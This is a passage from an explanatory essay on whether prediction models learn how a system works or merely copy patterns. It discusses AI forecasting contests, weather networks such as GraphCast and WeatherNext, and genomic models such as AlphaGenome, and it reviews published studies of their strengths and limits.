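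If a model that reads text spelled backwards scores just as well on BrainBench as one that reads it forwards, a sceptic can take this as evidence that the test doesn't require understanding. Scientists reason from an experiment's methods to its likely results, and a model that reads the conclusion first can hardly be doing that. A good score may only require knowing which terms tend to occur together.

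But the probability of a whole text is the same whether one calculates it from front to back or from back to front. Suppose 10% of papers use a certain drug, and 80% of those report lower brain activity. Then 8% of all papers do both. If 20% of all papers report lower activity, 40% of those must use the drug, which again gives 8%. So a perfect predictor would choose the same abstract either way. A defender of the models can therefore say that they learned what drugs do to brains, and that this knowledge doesn't depend on the order of reading.

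The real models were not perfect predictors. The backward models predicted both the test abstracts and other neuroscience papers less well than the forward models did, and their pattern of difficulty across test items matched the experts' even less closely. Luo and colleagues conclude that transformers are general pattern learners that can use almost any well-structured input, and they warn against treating transformers as models of how people process language. They also reject the view that such models are "stochastic parrots". Their result is good evidence that the models don't read as people do, but it doesn't show how much neuroscience the models learned. Reversing the text would also preserve most of the cues left by editing, so the experiment cannot rule out that the models used them.

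A cleaner test would ask for predictions of a study's results from its plan, before anyone had run it. There would be no edited abstract, and whoever wrote the plan would not yet know the result.

### Forecasting world events

In tournaments for forecasting world events, the answers don't exist yet when forecasters submit their predictions. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs such tournaments, points out that this makes it hard for test answers to leak into training data. The questions cover elections, wars, prices and product launches, whose causes nobody could list in full. Participants answer with probabilities, and the scoring rewards those who gave a high probability to what happened.

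The computer entrants are bots, programs that search for news, pass it to one or more language models and submit the resulting probabilities. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their skill. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on questions the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions could not influence the choice. It also hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. A score of zero means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the Pros did better:

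| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last line comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December. Its interval follows from the reported p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time by chance. This does not prove that the teams were equal, because either the Pros or the bots could still have been six points better. But the change since early 2025 is much too large to be luck. As recently as February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI systems would overtake the Pros by the middle of 2027.

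Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The ten best bots together almost matched the Pros in the summer, but a team of all 274 did worse, scoring −12.1. A vote helps only if the voters are good enough or their mistakes differ, as with the chess models that outplayed their sources.

The Metaculus Cup is open to everyone, so it is easier to win. An AI first won one of these seasonal contests on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the previous Cup and an AI came third. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

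The rules also favour persistence, because forecasters earn most by being closest to the truth for longest. A bot can check the news all day and return to every question. Metaculus's own simple bot finished 33rd of more than a thousand entrants in the spring Cup. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone ahead of it was in that group. Its high overall rank came largely from beating people who had hardly taken part.

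### Bots that may be copying the crowd

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 points and projected that models would catch up in November.

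In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports that the best system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, about other events, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. The institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) had raised this objection in the spring. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is sound.

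Market questions have a further problem, because the current price already combines the judgments of many people. If a market correctly puts an event at 90%, anyone who copies the number can expect a Brier score of 0.09, and nobody can expect to do better without information that the price doesn't already reflect. A bot could therefore tie with superforecasters without any judgment of its own. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) analysed 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added close to nothing to the price, and that newer models did no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much. This is a company's preprint, and its figures for people come from a single round, so the findings need independent confirmation.

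Some evidence suggests that models do more than copy. The company FutureSearch bets real money where its AI disagrees with the market, and the Hindustan Times article reports a gain of 6% since June on a starting sum of $100,000. Someone who only copied market prices could not expect to profit from them, although a few months of gains may be luck. In the contests against the Pros, the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, which made copying harder, but a bot might still have found market prices for similar questions elsewhere.

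### Research or judgment

Some people who build AI forecasting systems attribute the systems' success mainly to the research the systems do. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen argues that AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, but that it can do a week's research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The forecaster argues that people often use judgment because checking everything would take too long.

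The results fit this account fairly well. On ForecastBench, AI systems first caught up on questions generated from economic and other statistics, where looking up past frequencies helps most. In the spring contest against the Pros, the bots did better than the Pros on questions that asked for a number and worse on the other types, although only 21 questions asked for a number. Elaborate engineering seems to matter less. One man in Texas built the winning entry in the September Cup, and he says he spent less than 150 hours on it. It beat entries from four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

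Each side gathers its own evidence, so none of these contests can separate research from judgment. To separate the two, organisers would have to give both sides the same documents and forbid further searching. Many skilled forecasters also now use AI for research. If the Pros do too, a near tie is partly a comparison between bots and people who use similar tools.

Most questions in forecasting contests concern the next few months and ask only whether something will happen. Conditional questions ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. A forecaster who knows only how often crashes happen can answer the ordinary question but not the conditional one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on conditional questions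 about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them. The experts quoted in the article believed AI had improved since but was still behind the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast may rest on correlation alone, because the same economic trouble that decides an election can also bring down the stock market.

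## Weather forecasting from hundreds of millions of numbers

Forecasters can check a weather prediction within days and compare a network with an excellent existing method, the physics-based model. These models solve the equations of moving air, heat and moisture on a supercomputer, and they have improved for decades. Networks trained to reproduce past weather now forecast better than these models by most measures, which makes weather the best-documented case of a machine that learns by copying and handles a very large input. It is less clear how much the networks have captured of how the atmosphere works.

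### How GraphCast makes a forecast

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that Google DeepMind trained to forecast the weather up to ten days ahead. It covers the globe with a grid of 721 × 1,440 = 1,038,240 points, about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. Each point has five values for the surface, such as temperature and rainfall, and six values, such as wind and humidity, for each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. That makes 5 + 6 × 37 = 227 values per point, or 235,680,480 numbers for one state of the weather.

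The network receives the current state of the weather and the state six hours earlier, which together show how the weather is changing. It then predicts the state six hours ahead. It repeats this 40 times to produce a ten-day forecast, each time using its own latest predictions as input.

GraphCast makes each prediction in three stages. It first condenses the grid into 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe. Links about 110 kilometres long join neighbouring points, and sparser sets of longer links join points up to about 7,000 kilometres apart. The second stage has 16 rounds, and in each round every point combines its own numbers with those that arrive along its links. With the short links alone, information could travel only about 1,800 kilometres in 16 rounds, but the long links can carry it across the globe. The third stage converts the result into a change at every grid point and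 adds it to the current state.

Training lowered the squared difference between the predicted state and the actual one. The network predicted a single step at first, and later up to 12 steps in a row, or three days, which taught it to limit the errors that build up when it predicts from its own output.

### Why 57,000 states are enough

GraphCast learned from about 57,000 states of the atmosphere, four a day from 1979 to 2017. This seems too few for a function of hundreds of millions of inputs, and scientists long thought that forecasting from past data would need far more. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster who copies from the closest past match, like the program that beat Chronos on small chaotic systems. This doesn't work for the whole atmosphere, which never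 comes close enough to repeating itself.

GraphCast doesn't need a past example that matches the weather across the whole globe, because the next state at any point depends mostly on its surroundings. Even a wind of 50 metres per second carries air only 1,080 kilometres in six hours. GraphCast also uses the same parameters at every point, as convolutional networks do, and takes mountains and coastlines as extra inputs.

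Each pair of successive states therefore contains about a million examples of one local rule, and the whole archive contains about 59 billion. Most of these are nearly duplicates, but about 1.5 million remain even if we count only patches 1,000 kilometres across and one state every five days. If each whole-globe state counted as a single example, taking one every five days would give fewer than 3,000.

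GraphCast also has too few parameters to memorise the archive. If each of its 36.7 million parameters can store 3.6 bits, as Morris and colleagues measured for transformers, its total capacity is about 132 million bits. That is about 2,300 bits for each training state, which contains 236 million numbers. GraphCast isn't a transformer, so its capacity may differ, but even ten times as much would be too little to memorise the archive.

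### Accuracy and cost

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, a forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that was the most accurate single forecast from a physics-based model at the time. They tested both on weather from 2018, which was not in GraphCast's training data, and compared errors for 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time ahead. GraphCast had the smaller error in 90.3% of them. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere, far above the weather people experience.

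Part of this lead could come from blurring. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a weak storm spread over both paths. GraphCast's forecasts become blurrier with time, while HRES always shows one definite storm. To test this, the researchers blurred both sets of forecasts by the amounts that minimised their errors. GraphCast was still ahead in 88% of the comparisons.

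HRES takes around an hour on a supercomputer to produce a ten-day forecast, though at a finer resolution than GraphCast, which takes less than a minute on a single chip. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 such chips, or about 21,500 chip-hours. That is enough time to produce at least 1.3 million ten-day forecasts, or nearly 900 years' worth at four a day. Comparing only forecast times therefore leaves out training, which is most of GraphCast's computation.

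In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put into service its own AI models, built on a framework from Google DeepMind. According to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), the main one uses up to 99.7% less computing than the physics-based model it accompanies. TechSpot gives NOAA's range for the new systems as 91% to 99%. The same caution applies to these figures, since TechSpot quotes NOAA's Kleist as saying that the savings leave out training.

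NOAA also runs a hybrid that pools forecasts from its AI and physics-based models. Particle.news' *NOAA Deploys AI Weather Models, Including First Hybrid Ensemble* reports that in early checks the hybrid consistently did better than either kind alone. If this holds up, the two kinds of model make partly different errors, and each still contains information the other lacks.

### Forecasting cyclones

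Newer networks avoid blurring by producing an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that each show one possible future. ECMWF has long made ensembles by running its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting states. Google's GenCast and WeatherNext 2 make them with networks trained to give a realistic range of outcomes.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared these ensembles on tropical cyclones. For each storm, they turned the positions in an ensemble into a probability map and measured how much probability it gave to the storm's actual path. Among 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90%, and GenCast did better on 78%. The score leaves out forecasts in which the storm never appeared, but ECMWF's ensemble had more of those. The networks' lead over the physics-based ensemble was larger near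 cyclones than over the whole globe, even though cyclones make up a tiny part of the training data.

Both networks predicted peak winds that were too weak, although they placed the strongest winds better than ECMWF's ensemble did. After the researchers corrected for the winds being too weak overall, the networks also reproduced how wind strength and central pressure vary together from storm to storm. WeatherNext 2's training scored each variable at each place separately, so it didn't directly reward getting this relationship right. This is some evidence that the network learned part of how a cyclone works, though it may have learned only typical wind and pressure patterns and not the forces that connect them.

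A University at Albany study in *Geophysical Research Letters* tested a related Google model, WeatherNext Cyclone, on 385 tropical cyclones between June 2022 and May 2026. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), the model did better overall than NOAA's current hurricane models at every range from one to five days. Beyond one day, it was about as accurate as professional forecasters. It also predicted rapid intensification, when a storm's winds gain at least 35 miles per hour within a day, as reliably as existing tools and with fewer false alarms.

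The Albany team also found that the model tended to underestimate how strong storms could become, that its accuracy varied between oceans, and that it predicted too narrow a range of outcomes. Chalumeau and colleagues found the same tendency to underestimate storm strength, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample of storms.

In September 2026 Google announced WeatherNext 3, which forecasts hour by hour at a resolution of up to 5 kilometres. dpa-AFX (2026) reports Google's own claims that it beats the leading American and European systems on temperature, wind and humidity, and that its rainfall forecasts are 60% better than its predecessor's.

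### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from a network's training data to test how well it could forecast storms outside that data. The network still trained on many weaker cyclones, which follow the same physics, but it could not forecast the strong ones accurately.

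The network did better when it could learn from similar storms elsewhere. Hassanzadeh, Sun and colleagues call this translocation. A later study by Sun and others applied the idea to the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was unprecedented there but resembled events in other regions.

A network that uses the same rule everywhere should show translocation, because a cyclone in the Pacific also serves as an example for the Atlantic. The failure on stronger storms suggests that the rule is an approximation that holds within the range of the training data. A network that had learned how warm water feeds a storm should have been able to predict strong storms from weak ones, much as Newton's law can be applied to a second star.

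### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather allows a similar test without removing any data. In *Science Advances* in 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and others compared HRES with GraphCast and two similar networks, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on heat, cold and wind beyond any local record from 1979 to 2017. According to the summary in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), the networks underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors grew as records fell by larger margins. Zhang's team concluded that such networks have a limited ability to extrapolate. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) also reported the finding.

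The critics' main objection is that the networks and HRES were built to forecast different things. Suppose a city's record for July is 40 °C, and that conditions like today's lead to 36 °C nine times in ten and 42 °C one time in ten. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 36.6 °C. A network trained on squared error will therefore never forecast a record in these conditions, even if it has learned the odds exactly.

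A physics-based model calculates one possible future. If the chance of a record 42 °C is one in ten and the model reproduces those odds correctly, it forecasts 42 °C one time in ten, but usually on the wrong day. It predicts one record in ten, and nine in ten of its record forecasts are false alarms. A test that scores only record days ignores the false alarms, so a forecaster who said 42 °C every day would get a perfect score.

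This does not explain everything. On record days in this example, the average forecast is 5.4 degrees too low, for a squared error of about 29. The single forecast is exactly right one time in ten and otherwise 6 degrees too low, for a mean squared error of about 32. A physics-based model that does better than the network on this measure must therefore have better information about which days will break records, or one of the two must be biased towards or away from extremes.

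Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found that leaning was the main cause. Zhongwei Zhang is the second author of this paper too. They scored HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another network, Aurora, on the same records in several ways. The networks' errors on extremes were mostly misses, and those of HRES were mostly false alarms, so the result depended on how heavily a score punished each. The table gives the penalty under three scores when the forecast is one degree on one side of the record and the temperature turns out one degree on the other side:

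| Score | Penalty for a miss | Penalty for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on all days | 4 | 4 |
| Squared error on record days only | 4 | not counted |
| Squared error weighted towards extremes | 1 | 3 |

HRES tended to do best when only record days counted, while the networks generally did better on weighted scores. Counting only record days favours forecasts that exaggerate, and weighted scores may favour cautious ones. The best score also depends on who will use the forecast. For example, a city that can open cooling centres cheaply would rather have false alarms than misses.

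One way to reduce this problem is to convert each forecast into a probability, based on how often the model's forecasts of that kind were followed by an extreme. In the example, a forecast of 36.6 °C would become a one-in-ten chance of a record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) did this for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES. In most settings, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes, including record-breaking ones. But this measures how informative the forecasts could be after correction, and someone who reads the uncorrected forecasts will still see too few extremes.

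Ensembles need no such conversion because they already give probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For WeatherNext 2, the range was 9% to 17%.

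A standard statistical correction cut the share of records that ECMWF's ensemble missed to between 9% and 16%, so most of the misses came from errors that past data can fix. The networks still had better Brier scores, which also account for false alarms. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble's score by 24%, compared with 14% for the corrected ensemble.

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the test to weather well beyond the old records. Four AI ensembles forecast heat and cold better than ECMWF's ensemble at almost every lead time and margin beyond the record. Their advantage grew with the margin for heat, but for wind it shrank at larger margins and longer lead times. Some of the improvement came from the networks giving fewer false alarms on days when no record was broken.

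The choice of reference data also matters. Nobody knows the exact temperature at every grid point, so researchers compare forecasts with one of several reconstructions. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined older single-forecast models, changing only the reconstruction could reverse the ranking. The two ensemble studies' findings about ECMWF's ensemble also seem to conflict. Wessel and colleagues found it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found it forecast too many of the most extreme ones. The studies used different reference data, grids and thresholds, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

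These results weaken the claim that AI models fail as soon as weather passes a historical record. They are less informative about extrapolation, because the records are local. A record temperature in London may be an ordinary summer day in Madrid, so a network can forecast it by translocation, applying patterns it learned from one place to another. Sun's team set a harder test by removing strong cyclones from the training data. That experiment is worth repeating with an ensemble model, since a network that forecasts averages may underestimate rare storms for reasons other than a failure to extrapolate.

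### The missing butterfly effect

Another test of modelling is whether errors grow in a network as they do in the atmosphere. In the simplest chaotic systems, errors grow at a steady exponential rate, so a smaller starting error always allows a longer forecast. Meteorologists expect atmospheric forecasts to have a time limit however small the starting error, because small features such as thunderclouds change much faster than large weather systems. This limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Suppose an error takes eight days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest, four days to reach the medium-sized ones from the next size down, two days for the size below that, and so on. However small the error is at the start, it reaches the largest systems in less than 16 days, since 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ... never exceeds 16.

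Researchers test for the butterfly effect by running a model many times from slightly different starting states and measuring how quickly the winds diverge. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that Pangu-Weather lacked this rapid growth. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) found the same for GraphCast, where differences shrank briefly, then doubled about once a day.

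In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four newer ensemble models and report that these also have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth. The evidence is limited because they used a single starting date, and at a scale of about 400 kilometres three of the four models began with differences already as large as they could get. The fourth, NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a network, started with much smaller differences, but these did not grow as expected.

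Chen and colleagues also examined how energy moves between scales. In the atmosphere, some energy passes from small swirls to larger ones. The three models without physical equations had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not show the expected transfer, while NeuralGCM did. So a network can produce realistic-looking weather without reproducing the process that maintains it.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict past weather from the present, and got useful "backcasts" up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. Physics-based models can't do this. Running them backwards means undoing friction and mixing, like working out from a cup of milky coffee how someone poured the milk, and tiny errors grow very quickly.

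They traced both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a simplified system called Lorenz 96, with 8 slow variables representing large weather systems and 256 fast ones representing small features. Like the AI weather models, networks trained only on the slow variables, recorded at long intervals, forecast well, could predict the past and had no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on all variables at every time step showed rapid error growth and could not predict the past, much like the true system. Their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

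A network trained on coarse data learns the average influence of small features on large ones. It never represents the small features, so errors in them cannot grow and spread. This resembles Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained cellular automata, which could predict blocks of cells without following the detail inside them.

Pangu-Weather allows a test on real weather because its developers trained separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each on its own. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, small differences began to grow rapidly, and useful forecasts shortened from 9.3 days to 2.0. This fits their explanation, but the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour one, so part of the decline may be an ordinary build-up of errors. That network also produced more small-scale variation than the real data contain. Hassanzadeh and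 colleagues do not go as far as calling this growth the real butterfly effect.

The missing butterfly effect means that the networks model a smoother system than the atmosphere, one in which errors grow more slowly. It doesn't show that they merely memorised weather. The smoother system seems to be the better tool for forecasting next week's large-scale weather, but it may be a poor guide to how far ahead anyone could ever forecast.

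### Good forecasts for 33 days, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to study that question. They kept the model's parameters fixed and adjusted the starting state of the weather, whereas training adjusts the parameters and keeps the weather data fixed. For each starting date in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and used gradient descent to find small changes to the starting state that would have improved the forecast. They began with two days of weather and gradually extended the period.

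This worked for all 732 starting dates. After ten days, the average squared error was 86% lower than that of ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and the smallest improvement was 77%. For 61 of the dates, the researchers used more precise arithmetic and extended the period to 32 days. Those forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days, and some skill was detectable after 33. The changes were no larger than the usual uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere.

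Meteorologists usually put the limit for such forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim trace that figure to a 1966 report that extrapolated from an early computer model whose errors doubled every five days. More recent physics-based experiments suggest somewhat longer limits, such as 17 days outside the tropics. Vonich and Hakim argue that if GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from some starting state, the atmosphere is probably predictable at least that far ahead on large scales.

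The 33-day results are hindcasts, meaning forecasts of weather that has already happened, and the method needs data on that weather to find the starting state. It also adjusts roughly ten million numbers for each forecast. The adjustments could correct errors in the starting data, but they could equally cancel out GraphCast's own errors. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't show that the adjusted starting state is accurate.

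Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, to separate the two possibilities. If the changes had only made the data more accurate, Pangu-Weather should have benefited about as much as GraphCast. The adjustments reduced the error at four days by an average of 21% in Pangu-Weather and 62% in GraphCast, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. The comparison understates how much of the improvement carries over, because Pangu-Weather could use only one of the two adjusted states and had no input for vertical wind. Vonich and Hakim still accept that part of the gain comes from correcting GraphCast.

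Some of the corrections look real. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements independently suggest that the original data make part of this circulation too weak. So researchers can use a network to find errors in atmospheric data, even if its month-long hindcasts overstate how predictable the weather is.

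No one can yet find such starting states in real time. The experiment also cannot settle whether the two-week limit is wrong, because GraphCast lacks the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors that is supposed to cause that limit. A stronger test would give the adjusted states to a physics-based model that does show the effect.

### What the networks owe to physics

The 236 million numbers in each of GraphCast's states come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather called a reanalysis. To make it, ECMWF ran a 2016 version of its physics-based model forward for a few hours, corrected the result with observations from stations, balloons and satellites, and repeated this for decades of weather. Not all of the numbers were measured, because the model's equations filled the gaps where there were no instruments. Most AI weather models also need a starting state made this way for every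 new forecast.

GraphCast usually forecasts better than ECMWF's physics-based model, which an exact copy of that model could not do. It learns from the reanalysis, where each state includes observations made after the previous state. The network therefore learns to predict the corrected state, not the one the physics-based model would have forecast. As with Yudkowsky's list of primes, the training data are more accurate than the model that helped to produce them.

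Kleist nevertheless attributes much of the AI models' skill to this data, according to TechSpot. Lam and colleagues likewise write that their method should not be seen as replacing traditional forecasting. The training set was built using centuries of physics, although the network itself was given no equations of motion. The success of AI forecasting therefore does not show that a network could have learned to forecast the weather from scattered raw measurements alone.

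The networks also inherit the reanalysis's faults. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 and GenCast still predicted winds of about ERA5's strength after further training on better data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' results suggest that the networks also fail to reproduce the butterfly effect because of what the data leave out. A larger network trained on the same data would probably have both faults.

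Developers have begun to reduce this dependence. Wessel and colleagues mention the first networks that forecast directly from observations, and WeatherNext 3 can use hourly satellite measurements. If such networks come to match the others without training on any reanalysis, that would be much stronger evidence that copying can uncover how a system works. In fields without equations good enough to fill the gaps in the measurements, researchers can learn only from what they can observe.

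## Predictions from genomes and protein sequences

Biologists have no equations for predicting how a cell will work from its DNA sequence, so they can check a network's predictions only against experiments. Networks trained on experimental results now predict better than earlier methods many effects of DNA and how many small molecules attach to proteins. Tests with unusual inputs suggest that they often do this without having learned the underlying mechanism.

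### A million letters in, thousands of measurements out

Only about 2% of the human genome codes for proteins. The rest includes the regulatory sequences that switch genes on and off. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026), the geneticist Lluís Montoliu attributes much of the difference between a mouse and a turbot to these sequences, since the two have about the same number of genes.

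*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a network from Google DeepMind that predicts what such DNA does. AlphaGenome takes a stretch of 1,048,576 DNA letters as input and predicts 5,930 tracks for human cells. A track is a series of numbers along the DNA that records one kind of laboratory measurement in one type of cell or tissue, such as how much RNA liver cells make from each part of a gene. Other tracks show where the DNA is open to proteins, where cells cut and rejoin the RNA (splicing), and which distant stretches of DNA touch each other.

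AlphaGenome first uses convolutional layers to find short patterns and condense each block of 128 letters into one position. Its transformer layers then compare only 8,192 positions, or 67 million pairs, instead of comparing every letter with every other. Later layers restore single-letter detail. DeepMind also split each input into eight pieces of 131,072 letters and gave each piece to a separate processor. The processors exchange information in the transformer layers, so a regulatory sequence in one piece can affect the prediction for a gene in another.

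The human genome has about three billion letters, enough for only about 3,000 separate inputs of this size. But each input, like a weather map, contains many examples of the same local rules, because the same regulatory proteins attach to similar short sequences all over the genome. Links between distant sequences are rarer, so the network has fewer examples to learn them from.

DeepMind first trained several teacher networks to predict the measurements, then trained a single student network to reproduce their predictions on DNA with random mutations. Nobody had measured what the mutated DNA does, so the student had only the teachers' predictions to copy. It still did about as well as the average of several teachers, and sometimes better. On some tests, even a student with only one teacher outperformed that teacher.

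### Scoring a change of one letter

To predict what a genetic variant does, researchers run AlphaGenome on the standard sequence and on the altered one, and compare the two predictions. To see whether the variant affects a gene's activity, they compare the predicted RNA across that gene, and to see whether it opens up the DNA, they compare the predictions close to the variant. Each variant takes less than a second on one chip.

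Avsec and colleagues tried this on mutations from patients with a form of leukaemia. One mutation replaces a single C with ACG about 7,500 letters from a gene called *TAL1*, which can cause the cancer when it is too active. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that the mutation raises the gene's activity. The researchers then changed the nearby letters one at a time to see which ones the prediction depended on. They found that the mutation creates a place for a protein called MYB to attach, as laboratory work had shown in 2014. The prediction also depended on a second short pattern, which gives researchers something new to test because nobody knows its role yet.

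AlphaGenome matched or beat the best available model in 25 of 26 tests on variants. The exception was a laboratory test of splicing, where a specialised network called Pangolin did slightly better. But AlphaGenome still made many errors in predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi, the previous best model. With a confidence cutoff set so that 90% of the remaining predictions are correct, AlphaGenome covers 41% of the variants and Borzoi 19%.

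Avsec and colleagues list several limits of AlphaGenome. Its input of a million letters is long enough to contain both ends of 99% of confirmed links between genes and enhancers, which are regulatory sequences that can boost a gene from a distance. But it underestimates the effect of the most distant enhancers and still has difficulty predicting regulation from more than 100,000 letters away. It predicts a gene's overall activity well but is less good at predicting how that activity differs from one tissue to another. It also does not directly predict traits such as height or the risk of heart disease, which also depend on development and environment.

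Independent tests have had mixed results. Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute, who has some research funding from Google DeepMind, told Science Media Centre Spain that his institute had tested AlphaGenome on more than half a million new experiments. He said it performed very well but was "far from perfect". A smaller study, *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* (2026), compared AlphaGenome's predictions with new measurements on 166 variants. Its predictions of changes in RNA scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. The comparison is partly unfair because the experiment measured short pieces of DNA outside their normal surroundings, while AlphaGenome predicts what they do in the genome.

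### Differences between people

A network can predict well which genes are active but not how their activity differs between people. Suppose one gene makes 100 units of RNA in Anna and 110 in Ben, and another makes 2 units in Anna and 3 in Ben. A network that predicts 100 and 2 for both people ranks the genes correctly but predicts no difference between Anna and Ben.

In *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (2023), Huang, Shuai and colleagues tested four earlier networks on the genomes and measured gene activity of 421 people. Across genes within one person, the predictions of the best network, Enformer, had a correlation of 0.55 with the measurements. Across people, for one gene at a time, the average correlation was close to zero for all four networks. For some genes it was strongly negative, so the network had probably found a variant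 that mattered but predicted its effect in the wrong direction. The networks often disagreed about the direction, which suggests that the errors were closer to noise than to a shared mistake. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* reported similar errors of direction in predictions for 839 other people.

Avsec and colleagues had not tested AlphaGenome on personal genomes, but *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) did so for 300 genes in up to 50 tissues. The correlation across people between predicted and measured expression was positive for 2,459 of 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue, compared with 1,557 for Enformer. This is a large improvement for a network that learned from population averages, but simple statistical formulas, fitted separately for each gene to data on individuals,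 still predicted better overall.

An obvious remedy is to train the network on many people's genomes. *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* (Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with Enformer and 400 genes. The researchers trained the network on pairs of people to predict the difference in a gene's activity between them. This raised the average correlation for people who were not in the training data from 0.06 to 0.28, about as good as the simple formulas, but it brought no improvement for 670 genes that were not in the training data.

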